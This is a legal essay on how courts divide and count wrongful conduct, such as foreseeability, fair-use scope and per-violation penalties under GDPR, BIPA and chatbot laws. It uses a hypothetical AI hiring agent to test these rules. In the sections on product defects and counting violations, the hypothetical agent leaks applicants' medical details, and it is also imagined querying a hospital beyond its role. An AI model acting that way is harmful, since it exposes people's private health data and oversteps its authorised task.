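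Fennell follows Grady in preferring the whole fence, because the alternative would encourage clubs that aren't sure how high to build to err on the low side. A club that builds too high pays for the extra fence, though the benefit goes to pedestrians, while a club that builds too low would pay only for accidents that a six-foot fence would have stopped. Letting claimants rely on the whole fence corrects this bias without making liability unlimited. Nobody could sue over a ball that left at sixty feet, since a sixty-foot fence would cost more than it was worth. And if the club had built six feet of fence, the family could complain only about the missing two feet, and would lose.

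### One lapse or an error rate

Courts tend to divide human conduct more finely than the operation of machines. Suppose a surgeon leaves a sponge inside one patient in a million. Counting the sponges again would have taken her a moment, so she was negligent in that operation, even if she was careful in the other 999,999. If a sponge-counting machine fails equally often, Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat expect a court to ask whether a machine with a lower error rate would have been worth its price. It might not have been, in which case the patient gets no compensation.

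The same difference could arise between recruiters and AI agents. If a check costs €0.50 and a leak costs €1,000, checking every email is worthwhile when more than one in 2,000 leaks. The hiring agent leaks at sixty times that rate. If a better agent leaked only once in 5,000 emails, leaving its emails unchecked would be a reasonable policy, so an applicant whose illness it disclosed would lose a claim. A recruiter who made the same mistake once in 5,000 emails could still be liable, because a court would ask only whether she should have read that email again.

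Cooter and Porat worry that this gives people a reason to choose machines even when humans would be safer. They would let people defend themselves by showing that a mistake was a rare lapse. Fennell would instead make those who use automated processes pay for every failure, whatever the error rate. Her proposal seems better suited to AI agents, because a company whose agent sends thousands of emails can predict roughly how many will go wrong and insure against them. Unlike a rule about error rates, it also gives the company a reason to consider how many emails it sends. In practice, people may be held liable less often than this comparison suggests, since Grady finds that American courts increasingly let juries forgive ordinary lapses.

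### How generally to describe the harm

Two British cases from 1963 show how much the description of the harm can matter. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a House of Lords case, Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended during a tea break, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in to play and knocked a lamp into the hole. Paraffin vapour exploded and burned him severely. Anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, but the experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion.

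According to *Remoteness of Damages*, the Post Office's lawyer argued that a thirty-foot flame was different in kind from anything one might expect of a small naked flame. The judges disagreed and found for the boy. Lord Reid said that a defendant is liable even if the harm is worse in degree than expected, and escapes liability only if the harm differs in kind. Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and explosion "too fine to warrant acceptance".

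The England and Wales Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963) nine months later. A factory worker had knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten sodium cyanide at 800°C. Nobody thought this was dangerous, and two men moved closer to look. A minute or two later, a chemical change in the cover released steam, and the liquid erupted and burned Doughty, who was standing nearby. His lawyer argued that burns from splashing were foreseeable and that the eruption was only a more dramatic splash. The court held that an eruption was a different kind of accident from a splash, and Doughty lost the £150 the trial judge had awarded him.

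Doughty would have had a much stronger case if the court had described his harm as "burns from hot liquid", which is about as general as the description that helped the boy. The hiring agent's supplier could try the same defence as Doughty's employer. The supplier might have foreseen that the agent could send somebody the wrong applicant's results, but not that it would console rejected applicants by describing the winner's disability. The harm would then be foreseeable if described as "disclosing an applicant's personal data", but not if described as "disclosing a disability as consolation".

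### How much time to include

Mark Kelman argued in *Interpretive Construction in the Substantive Criminal Law* (1981) that courts also choose how much of the past to consider, usually without defending the choice. For example, he compared two American criminal cases. In one, police took a drunk man called Martin from his home to a public road, and a court convicted him of being drunk in public. An appeal court reversed the conviction because he hadn't gone there voluntarily. In the other, a driver called Decina, who had epilepsy, lost consciousness at the wheel and killed four children. He wasn't acting voluntarily when the car hit them either, but the court let the prosecution proceed because he had chosen to drive knowing that he might have a seizure.

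Kelman pointed out that the court in Martin's case could have looked further back too, because Martin may have done something at home that made the police likely to come and take him away. Neither man acted voluntarily within a narrow time frame, but perhaps both did within a wider one.

The hiring agent's employer was asleep at 2.14 a.m., so he did nothing wrong if the frame covers only that moment. A frame that includes the previous evening also covers his instruction to the agent to fill the vacancy by morning. One that goes back a few months may also cover his decision to buy a cheaper version with no privacy filter. A wide frame can also help him, for instance if the agent had already sent 50,000 emails without a leak and he had good reason to trust it.

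### Whether the reason for the duty settles the description

One reply to these difficulties is that the reason for a duty limits how we can describe its breach and the resulting harm. Lord Justice Diplock reasoned this way about the factory accident. The employer had to avoid dropping things into the bath because the liquid might splash people standing within about a foot. Nobody knew that the cover could explode, so the employer could have immersed it on purpose without being negligent. Knocking it in by accident therefore did not breach a duty to prevent explosions. In the manhole case, the workers should have guarded the lamps because children might burn themselves, and a child was burned.

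Grady (2013), in *Causation and Foreseeability*, quotes Warren Seavey's version of the principle: "the reasons for creating liability should limit it". In Seavey's example, a kidnapper who drives carefully but runs over a pedestrian isn't liable to the pedestrian's family in a civil case, presumably because the law forbids kidnapping for reasons unrelated to road safety.

This reply deals well with the supplier's defence. Medical notes should be kept out of emails because strangers might read them, and that reason applies whether the agent includes the notes by mistake or as consolation. It wouldn't apply if a very long medical note crashed the recipient's old computer and destroyed her accounts. The reply also helps with time frames. Driving with epilepsy is dangerous because of what may happen after the driver loses consciousness, so the court had good reason to include Decina's decision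 to drive. A ban on public drunkenness gives much less reason to investigate what Martin was doing at home.

Grady objects that the principle makes little economic sense. If the purpose of liability is to deter carelessness, any limit on liability weakens the deterrent, so the limits need a different justification, such as preventing the damage that liability itself can cause. Another problem is that the principle rules out many descriptions but can leave more than one, because people can describe the reason more or less generally. The workers' duty to guard the manhole might have been meant to prevent burns, or to prevent any injury to children who wandered in. If the boy had caught a disease from a rat in the hole, he would win on the second version but not on the first.

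### Whether an act belongs to the job

An applicant may win without proving that the employer was careless. Under vicarious liability, which American lawyers often call *respondeat superior*, an employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their work. English courts ask whether the wrong was closely enough connected with what the employee was authorised to do, and the answer depends partly on how the judges describe the job.

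The UK Supreme Court considered this question in two cases about the supermarket chain Morrisons. In 2016 it held the company liable for a petrol station attendant who had followed a customer to his car and assaulted him. The judges described the attendant's job as serving customers and responding to their inquiries, and treated the assault as part of one sequence of events that began with an inquiry. In 2020 the court considered an employee whose task was to send payroll data to outside auditors, but who also put the details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The lower courts had held Morrisons liable, but the Supreme Court reversed because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company and not doing its business.

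Some scholars propose applying the same doctrine to AI agents. The twelve leaks would probably fall within the scope of the hiring agent's work, since it was writing to applicants as instructed and was not acting on a grudge. The case would be harder if the agent asked a hospital whether an applicant was healthy enough for the post. If the agent's job is described as "vetting applicants", the request looks like an overzealous way of doing it, but if the job is "ranking applications", the request looks like a different activity.

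O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out another obstacle. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and software has no legal duties, so it can't commit one. A court could ask whether a human who did the same things would have broken the law. O'Keefe thinks this will become difficult as agents do things no human could, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once. He would rather give AI agents legal duties, though not necessarily rights. The comparison with a human works well enough for the twelve leaks, since a recruiter could have sent the same emails.

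Courts can sometimes avoid the problem by holding the company responsible for its own carelessness. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its information accurate, so it didn't have to decide what the chatbot's job was.

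The doctrine works least well when several companies' agents act together. In a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan describes an agent that passes part of its work to a second company's agent, which calls on a third. No human chose that combination, so it is hard to say who authorised what the third agent did. A California law in force since January 2026 stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't specify how several companies should share liability. Srinivasan suggests several rules, including a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. That would give claimants someone to sue, but it could be unfair to a developer that could not inspect the other agents.

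### One use of books or several

In June 2025, two judges in the same California court divided very similar conduct differently. Both cases concerned how companies had obtained books to train their models. The conduct was the developers' own copying, so neither judge had to decide whether a model can act.

American copyright law allows copying without permission if it is "fair use". Courts consider four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market. They can't apply these factors until they have decided what the use was.

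In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup described how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It later bought millions of printed books, scanned them and threw away the paper. It kept both sets of files in a permanent "research library" and trained its models on some of the books. Anthropic argued that all this copying had one use, training. The authors who sued said that building the library was a separate use, and Alsup agreed. He pointed out that the company had kept pirated books even after deciding not to train on them, and that engineers could copy them for other purposes.

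Anthropic relied on an earlier case about video games, saying that the court had considered only the ultimate use and not a series of "atomized acts". Alsup replied that the copying in that case did have only one purpose, to make games compatible with a console. He preferred a case about the oil company Texaco, whose employees used scientific articles in a central library, in their own offices and occasionally in the laboratory. In that case, different uses of the same articles could have different legal results.

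Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025), expressly disagreeing with Alsup's approach. Meta had also downloaded pirated books, after trying to license some. Chhabria accepted that downloading was a different use from the copying done during training, but held that he had to consider the downloading in light of its ultimate purpose. Since training was a fair purpose, the downloading was fair too. He applied this reasoning even to a first download Meta had made to find out whether the books were worth training on.

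| Conduct | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the books | Fair use | Fair use |
| Scanning purchased books | Fair use, for a separate reason | Not at issue |
| Downloading pirated books | Part of building a library, so not fair use | Part of training, so fair use |
| Sharing pirated files while downloading | Not decided | Left for later |

*Fair Use and AI Training* (Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues) describes this as a difference between judging each step separately and treating the steps as one process. That is largely right, but the evidence also differed. Chhabria found no good evidence that Meta had downloaded books for anything except training and related experiments, whereas Anthropic had kept its library for any use that might arise.

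Alsup's approach is more convincing when a company keeps copies for other purposes. Otherwise, one good use could excuse any amount of earlier copying. But he also doubted that pirating a book could ever be fair use when the company could have bought it, even if the company used the copy only for training and then deleted it. He didn't base his decision on that broader view, and the existence of a separate library can't support it.

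The judges also described the harm to authors differently. Alsup thought competition from books written with AI was no more relevant to copyright than competition from schoolchildren who had learned to write well. Chhabria thought a flood of competing books could replace the originals even if none of them copied any text. He ruled for Meta because these authors had presented no meaningful evidence of such harm, but said authors with better evidence would often win.

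Because Alsup treated the downloads separately from training, he ordered a trial over the pirated library. In July 2025, he allowed the authors to represent other copyright owners whose books Anthropic had taken from two pirate collections. In September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval. If he had treated the downloads as part of training, the piracy claim might well have failed, and Anthropic would have had little reason to pay so much.

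Chhabria's ruling bound only the thirteen authors who had sued Meta, and it didn't end their case. Meta had used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file may also upload parts of it to others. Although Chhabria combined downloading with training, he left uploading as a separate question, so the authors could still claim that Meta had distributed their books this way.

Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025) notes that other courts will have to decide for themselves which uses to consider. Some claimants already treat downloading as a separate wrong. Music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics tried to add a claim about pirated downloads. In October 2025 another judge refused to allow the claim, partly because the publishers had waited too long to investigate it. They filed a new lawsuit about the downloads in January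 2026.

### From a bad output to a defective product

Product liability law lets claimants avoid describing anyone's conduct, because a manufacturer can be liable for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. The central question is then whether the product was defective, and the first American chatbot cases suggest that the answer will depend on how people describe the defect.

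Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not insofar as they concerned ideas or expressions in the conversations. Garcia could therefore rely more easily on the missing age check than on a particular harmful message. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

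The parents of Adam Raine, who died at sixteen, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT's design was defective. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. An evaluator who tested only single responses might therefore miss failures that appear in conversations lasting for hours. The alleged defect could be one response, the deterioration of the safeguards over a long conversation, or the lack of a feature that ends dangerous conversations.

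In many American states, a claimant who alleges a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Choosing that alternative is very close to choosing an untaken precaution. The hiring agent's design looks defective if the alternative is an email tool that can't open medical notes, but probably not if the alternative is an agent that never makes mistakes. A manufacturing defect requires only that an item depart from its intended design. Every leak would be a defect if each email were an item, but if the item is the software, all copies may be exactly as the supplier intended, and the claimant has to challenge the design instead.

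The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability it has to keep learning. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises later from an update within its control, so the product being assessed can change after it is sold.

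The Directive makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. But the Directive covers only certain harms, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data. Invasion of privacy isn't enough by itself. If one of the twelve applicants developed clinical depression because of the leak, she might have a claim, while the other eleven would have to rely on other laws.

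Product liability therefore removes the need to decide whether the wrong was one email, one missing check or the whole deployment, but it leaves a similar choice about how to describe the defect. The description can refer to one output (the hiring agent "disclosed a diagnosis") or to a rate (it "leaks in 3% of emails"). If it refers to a rate, the court must decide what rate the public is entitled to expect.

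In a 2015 case about Boston Scientific's pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice held that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may treat each of them as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. It justified this by the high risk to patients. Suppose an AI system that controls insulin pumps calculates a dangerous dose for one patient in 10,000, and all the affected patients are children. A court could classify an adult's pump as defective if the group is every pump that runs the software, but the adult would need some other proof if the group is only the pumps that children use.

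## Counting violations and setting penalties

Compensation usually depends on how much harm the victim suffered, so a court can often award it without deciding how many wrongs there were. But penalties often depend on the number of violations, as do statutory damages, which a law fixes in advance so that victims don't have to prove their losses. At €1,000 per violation, the employer would owe €12,000 if each of the hiring agent's twelve leaks counts as a violation, but €1,000 if the whole night counts as one.

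### The unit of prosecution

American lawyers call the amount of conduct that makes up one offence the unit of prosecution. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell v. United States* (1955) concerned a man who took two women across a state line for prostitution on one trip in one vehicle. The Mann Act set a maximum of five years in prison for transporting "any woman or girl" for that purpose. The trial judge counted one offence for each woman and imposed two consecutive terms of two and a half years each.

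The Supreme Court reversed and held that he had committed one offence. Justice Frankfurter wrote that Congress may choose any unit it likes and could make every stick in a bundle a separate crime if it said so. But the Mann Act didn't say whether to count women or trips, and both sides had reasonable arguments. In such cases, courts should choose the reading with the lighter punishment, a principle called the rule of lenity. Three justices dissented because they thought Congress wanted to protect each woman and surely hadn't meant to make things easier for people who transported women "by the bus load".

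The majority's rule is a sensible default because it makes the legislature responsible for harsh punishments and gives it a reason to define what counts as one offence, even though the dissenters explained the Act's purpose better. But *Bell* didn't settle every case. An opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *McCray v. U.S.* (1972) raised the question of whether a man who travels around the country with the same woman, in one continuous enterprise, commits a new offence at every state line.

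### When several acts are one course of conduct

A court may have to decide whether the charges concern the same conduct before it counts units. In *State v. Schoonover*, a 2006 Kansas Supreme Court case, police had found a man unconscious in a car full of chemicals and equipment for making methamphetamine. A jury convicted him on seven counts, and he argued that several of them punished him more than once for the same offence.

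The court held that he could win only if the convictions arose from the same conduct and the law defined that conduct as a single offence. It listed four factors that help to show whether conduct is "unitary":

- whether the acts happened at or near the same time
- whether they happened in the same place
- whether one act caused another, and in particular whether something intervened between them
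- whether a "fresh impulse" motivated some of the conduct.

If the conduct is unitary and all the charges fall under one law, the court looks for that law's unit of prosecution. If the charges fall under different laws, it asks whether each offence requires proof of something the other doesn't. Schoonover's drug offences passed this test, so the convictions stood.

The hiring agent's leaks may not be crimes, but the factors are still a useful guide. If one faulty template produced all twelve, they look like unitary conduct. If the agent made a different mistake each time, the leaks still happened on one night and in one system, but no leak caused another. If the employer read a complaint about a leak at 3 a.m. and told the agent to carry on, his decision would be an intervening event and a fresh impulse, so any later leaks would probably be separate conduct.

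A single course of conduct can still contain many offences if the law defines a small unit. The Kansas court cites a 1915 case in which a man cut into six mail bags in a single transaction. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld six convictions because Congress had intended to punish the damage to each bag. Under a law that penalised "each disclosure of health information", twelve disclosures would likewise be twelve violations, even if they all came from one template.

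### Whether dividing conduct makes punishment arbitrary

Under this approach, a legislature can choose almost any unit. *Dividing Crime, Multiplying Punishments* (Stinneford, 2015) argues that judges limited that freedom before the twentieth century. When prosecutors proposed a new unit, judges asked whether it would allow several charges for a single course of conduct. If so, they asked whether the combined punishment would be arbitrary in relation to the offender's guilt, judged against long-standing practice.

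In an English case of 1777, magistrates had convicted a baker of four offences of working on a Sunday for selling four small loaves. Lord Mansfield allowed only one, because otherwise every stitch a tailor sewed on a Sunday would be a separate offence. In 1887 the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of Snow, a Mormon who had lived with seven women for 35 months. Prosecutors had divided this period into three parts, and Snow received six months in prison for each. The Court pointed out that prosecutors could equally have divided it into months, for a total sentence of 17½ years, or into weeks, for 74 years. It held that he had committed one continuous offence.

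Judges didn't always intervene. A Vermont court convicted a liquor seller named O'Neil of 307 illegal sales and fined him $6,140. He couldn't pay, so he received a prison sentence of more than 54 years. In Massachusetts, prosecutors had charged a similar seller, Pervear, with one count of keeping illegal premises, and he received a $50 fine and a three-month sentence. In 1892 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide whether O'Neil's punishment was cruel and unusual, because that constitutional ban did not then apply to the states. Justice Field dissented, writing that a state may punish somebody for drinking one drop of liquor but may not count each drop in a glass as a separate offense.

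Stinneford's main modern example is Weldon Angelos, a 24-year-old with no criminal record who sold marijuana to a government informant three times, for $350 each time. A jury convicted him on three counts of possessing a gun in connection with drug dealing. The first count carried at least five years and each further count at least 25, so the judge had to sentence him to 55 years and a day. Prosecutors could often lengthen such a sentence by having the informant buy again before the arrest. (Congress changed the rule in 2018, so that the 25-year minimum applies only after an earlier conviction has become final.)

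The old test suits software well because a program can perform more acts without making anyone more blameworthy. The employer who approved one bad template was no more careless if the agent sent it to twelve applicants than if it sent it to two. But there is no long-standing practice of punishment involving AI agents to compare with, and more victims mean more harm. The test is a good reason to reject penalties per tool call, since the number of calls depends on how an engineer wrote the program, but a much weaker objection to penalties per person exposed.

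### How European authorities count infringements

The GDPR sets maximum fines but no minimum. The maximum is €20 million or 4% of a company's annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the more serious infringements, and €10 million or 2% for the less serious ones. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) tell authorities to decide how many things they are punishing before they calculate a fine.

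The authority first decides whether what the company did was one conduct or several, much as the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had to decide whether downloading and training were one use. Several operations form one conduct if they are "linked", which requires a single will and a connection in context, space and time so close that an objective observer would see one coherent conduct. Context includes whose data the company used, for what purpose and in what way. The Board warns authorities not to assume a link too easily, because doing so would weaken deterrence.

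| The Board's example | Conducts |
|---|---|
| A bank requests a credit check on somebody and stores the result | 1 |
| A data broker collects shoppers' histories without a legal basis and, in the same decision, chooses not to tell them or keep the required records | 1 |
| A company sends marketing emails without a legal basis to several groups of people, in waves during one day | 1 |
| A public authority runs an intrusive background check, demands excessive information from its suppliers five days later, and fails to report a hack the following week | 3 |

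If there were several conducts, the authority imposes a fine for each, and no single maximum applies to the total. If there was only one, the authority determines how many infringements it involved. An infringement is a legal description of what the company did wrong, so one conduct can involve several infringements, just as, on Davidson's theory, one act can have several descriptions.

The authority next checks whether one infringement displaces another. This can happen when one rule is a more specific version of the other, when one is only a fallback for the other, or when breaking one regularly leads to breaking the other. If it does, the authority fines the company only for the infringement that remains.

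If neither displaces the other, the company is guilty of both, but the total fine can't exceed the maximum for the more serious one. The Board applies the same ceiling when one conduct breaks the same rule several times, as the marketing emails do. The GDPR mentions only breaches of "several provisions", but the Board thinks it would be unfair to treat someone who broke one rule repeatedly more harshly than someone who broke several different rules.

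If a single template caused the hiring agent's twelve leaks, they closely resemble the marketing emails. The leaks broke the same rules in one night, during one job. They exposed twelve different people, which weakens the link between them a little, but the marketing emails also went to many people. The authority would probably find one conduct with repeated infringements. If the employer discovered the leaks the next morning and decided to hide them, his failure to report them would arguably be a second conduct, because it came from a new decision. The data broker's failure to inform people wasn't a separate conduct, but the broker had planned it from the start.

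Suppose the employer's turnover is €100 million. Four per cent of that is €4 million, so the higher maximum of €20 million applies. The ceiling is €20 million for one conduct and €240 million for twelve. Neither figure should matter here, because a fine must be proportionate and the leaks caused €12,000 of harm. The count matters more for a large platform whose conduct is serious enough for a fine near the maximum.

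### What "one will" means when software acts

The Board's test requires a single will but doesn't specify whose will counts when an AI agent carries out the operations. The employer is the one fined, so his will seems the natural one to consider. He gave one instruction that evening, which suggests one conduct. If an employer told an agent to "handle all our recruitment" and left it running for five years, the requirement of a close connection in time and context should stop him from claiming that the whole period was one conduct.

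Looking for the agent's will gives much less stable results. An agent that plans the whole night in one session might have one will, if it has any. If the same model handled each applicant in a new session, with no memory of the others, there might be 400. A supplier could switch between these designs to save money, or divide the agent into a reader, a writer and a checker. A fine shouldn't depend on either choice.

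The court of appeals in *Bell* accepted that the man had made one journey, but thought his unlawful purpose must have been "selective and personal" to each woman. On that reasoning, an agent that chose a different illness for each email to suit the reader would have committed twelve offences, while one that pasted illnesses in by mistake might have committed one. The Supreme Court reversed the decision because the Mann Act was unclear, rather than because it had a different theory of purpose.

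To judge whether the twelve leaks came from "one will", an authority could ask whether they all followed from one decision by the people in charge, such as letting the email tool open medical notes. "One will" can't mean a single intention to break the law, because the relevant GDPR provision also covers negligent infringements. Every leak also followed from the decision to use an agent, so the decision has to be more specific than that. A reasonable test is whether changing it would have prevented all the leaks and still let the agent do the job. By this test, the leaks are one conduct if a single setting caused them, however many sessions or modules the software had.

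### Fingerprints in Illinois

The amount a company owes can depend heavily on what counts as one violation, as it does under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. The act prohibits companies from collecting or disclosing fingerprints and similar data without informed consent. A person can sue for $1,000 "for each violation" if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted intentionally, or for actual losses if those are greater.

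Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant. Employees had to scan a fingerprint to open their pay records or use a computer, and an outside company checked each scan. According to Cothron, White Castle didn't ask for her consent until 2018. White Castle replied that she had sued too late, because any claim had arisen with her first scan after the Act took effect in 2008. She answered that each scan gave her a new claim, so the dispute over how to count violations began as a dispute over the deadline for suing.

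In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court agreed with Cothron, by four votes to three, that a claim under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act arises with every scan and every transmission. The system had to capture her fingerprint each time to compare it with the stored copy. The Act also requires companies to say how long they will collect the data, which suggests that collection can happen more than once.

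The dissenters replied that White Castle couldn't obtain something it already had. They argued you can tell someone your middle name any number of times, but can "disclose it to them only once". They also thought the Act protects people's control over their biometric data, and that Cothron lost that control with the first scan. The majority had the better reading of "collect", and the dissenters had the better reading of "disclose". The Act's purpose doesn't settle the question, because a worker might reasonably want the chance to refuse each scan even if the company already has her fingerprint.

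White Castle estimated that damages for as many as 9,500 employees could exceed $17 billion, or about $1.8 million per employee. The majority answered that courts must apply clear wording even when the results are harsh. But it added that damages appeared to be discretionary, that nothing in the Act suggested that legislators intended to destroy businesses, and that the legislature might want to clarify the rule.

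The Illinois General Assembly amended *740 ILCS 14/20* in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, and the person can recover at most once. The same applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. If a negligent employer scans a worker's fingerprint 1,000 times in a year by the same method, it commits one violation.

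| What the employer did | Maximum at $1,000 per scan or transmission | Maximum after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Collected the scans | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Also sent each scan to one outside company | $2,000,000 | $2,000 |
| Also sent each scan to two outside companies | $3,000,000 | $3,000 |

The right-hand column assumes that a worker can recover separately for collection and for disclosure to each recipient, which seems the natural reading. The amendment defines its unit unusually carefully, but if an employer replaces its wall-mounted scanner with a phone app, a worker could still argue that the app is a new "method of collection" and claim another $1,000.

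The amendment didn't say whether it covered lawsuits that had already begun. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, answered that question in April 2026 in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, where it considered three cases together. In one, truck driver Reginald Clay alleged that a railway company had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan, he could have received $7.5 million.

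Under Illinois law, a change to remedies applies to pending cases but a change to people's rights does not. The claimants argued that the amendment affected their rights because it had turned thousands of violations into one. A trial judge in another case had supported this view, writing that whether somebody was "injured just once or injured more than a thousand times" was a matter of substance. According to the law firm Paul Hastings' *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application*, one of the trial courts had vacated its own earlier ruling and adopted the claimants' view.

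The Seventh Circuit disagreed because the legislature had changed only the section on damages, not the section that says what companies must do. The court added that the decision in *Cothron* covered only when claims arise, not how much each scan is worth. A claim can therefore still arise with every scan, but each person can recover only once. Illinois law now counts by scan for deadlines and by person for damages, which is consistent because deadlines and damages serve different purposes.

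The decision is a federal court's prediction of how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, so state courts could still disagree. Illinois appellate courts had not yet addressed the question when the law firm Thompson Coburn published *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect lower settlements. Large sums remain at stake because companies can scan many people. Bilyk (2026), in *Judge clears tracks for trucker class action against Union Pacific*, describes a separate lawsuit that may include more than 22,000 drivers. If each driver recovered once, the total would be $22 million if the company was negligent and $110 million if it was reckless. If each driver recovered separately for 1,500 reckless scans, the total would be $165 billion.

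### AI laws with penalties per violation

Several new AI laws use the same wording that caused trouble in Illinois. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), allows an injured user to recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 "per violation", but doesn't define a violation. The law firm ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) warns that damages could add up when a user interacts with a chatbot repeatedly.

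One of the law's duties is to remind users known to be children, at least every three hours of continuing interaction, that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Suppose a teenager talks to a chatbot for seven hours without a break on each of 100 days, and the chatbot never gives either of the two reminders due each day.

| Unit | Violations | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| User | 1 | $1,000 |
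| Day | 100 | $100,000 |
| Missed reminder | 200 | $200,000 |

The wording of this duty favours counting each missed reminder as a violation, since the operator has to give one every three hours. Other duties in the same law suggest larger units. An operator must take "reasonable measures" to stop its chatbot from encouraging children to engage in sexually explicit conduct. If it took none, that is arguably one violation, even if the chatbot produced fifty such messages. The law also limits claims to people who suffered an injury because of a violation, so the teenager may have to show that the missing reminders harmed her.

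The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar gap in a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales. The state wanted a civil penalty for every false statement a salesman made, but the court counted customers instead. That precedent favours one violation per user, but an operator can't rely on it with any confidence because it concerned several false statements to each customer, not failures that continued for 100 days.

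Oregon's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also sets damages of $1,000 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* explains that users in Washington can instead recover their actual damages, which a court may increase to up to triple the amount, subject to a $25,000 cap. This largely avoids the problem of counting violations, but someone who can't prove a financial loss may receive little.

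Some laws count violations by units of time. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, allows penalties of $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues. A 30-day violation could therefore cost a company between $60,000 and $1.2 million, and the company can't reduce the number of days by combining its messages. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California passed further laws in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions. Sessions are harder to count than days because someone must decide whether a child who closes an app and reopens it a minute later has started a new session.

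### Whether a cap weakens deterrence

The strongest argument for counting every scan is that a company needs a reason to stop. The Seventh Circuit observed in 2021 that companies would have "little incentive to course correct" if later violations had no consequences. The claimants in *Clay* repeated the argument in 2026. The court replied that every change in damages affects behaviour, so an effect on behaviour couldn't show that the amendment had changed anybody's rights. That answers the legal question, but a legislator still has to decide whether a cap per person deters enough.

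Suppose an employer has 100 workers who each scan a fingerprint four times a day without having consented. After the first day, the employer owes up to $100,000 under the Illinois amendment for collecting the scans, and another year of scanning the same workers adds nothing if the employer remains only negligent. But an employer that continues after learning about the law is probably reckless, which raises the maximum to $500,000. Each new worker also raises the maximum, and a court can order the scanning to stop. The law therefore still deters continued scanning despite the cap, but once the employer is reckless, the cap removes most of the financial reason to stop.

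Counting every scan has a similar weakness. At $1,000 a scan, the same employer owes $400,000 a day. If the business is worth $10 million, after 25 working days it owes everything it has, and further scans cost it nothing more. The risk of ruin gives the employer a powerful reason to comply before that point, but little reason to stop scanning once it has passed it.

The European Data Protection Board tries to avoid both problems. It says that authorities must count every infringement when setting a fine, even though the same maximum applies to one infringement or many. An authority might fine the hiring agent's employer €20,000 for one leak and €60,000 for twelve, while the maximum stays at €20 million. This works well in most cases, but once a fine reaches the maximum, further infringements can't increase it. The approach also depends on the authority's judgment, and the Board deliberately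 gives no formula from which a company could calculate its fine in advance.

A legislature that wants predictable penalties could charge the full amount for the first violation against each person and a small amount for each repetition. At $1,000 for a worker's first scan and $5 for each later one, 1,000 scans of one worker would cost $5,995. An employer that scanned 100 workers that often each year would owe about $600,000, enough to make consent forms worthwhile but far below the $100 million it would owe at $1,000 a scan. For AI agents, a better rule would charge for each person affected and then for each day the company leaves a known fault uncorrected, because a program can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone can stop it.
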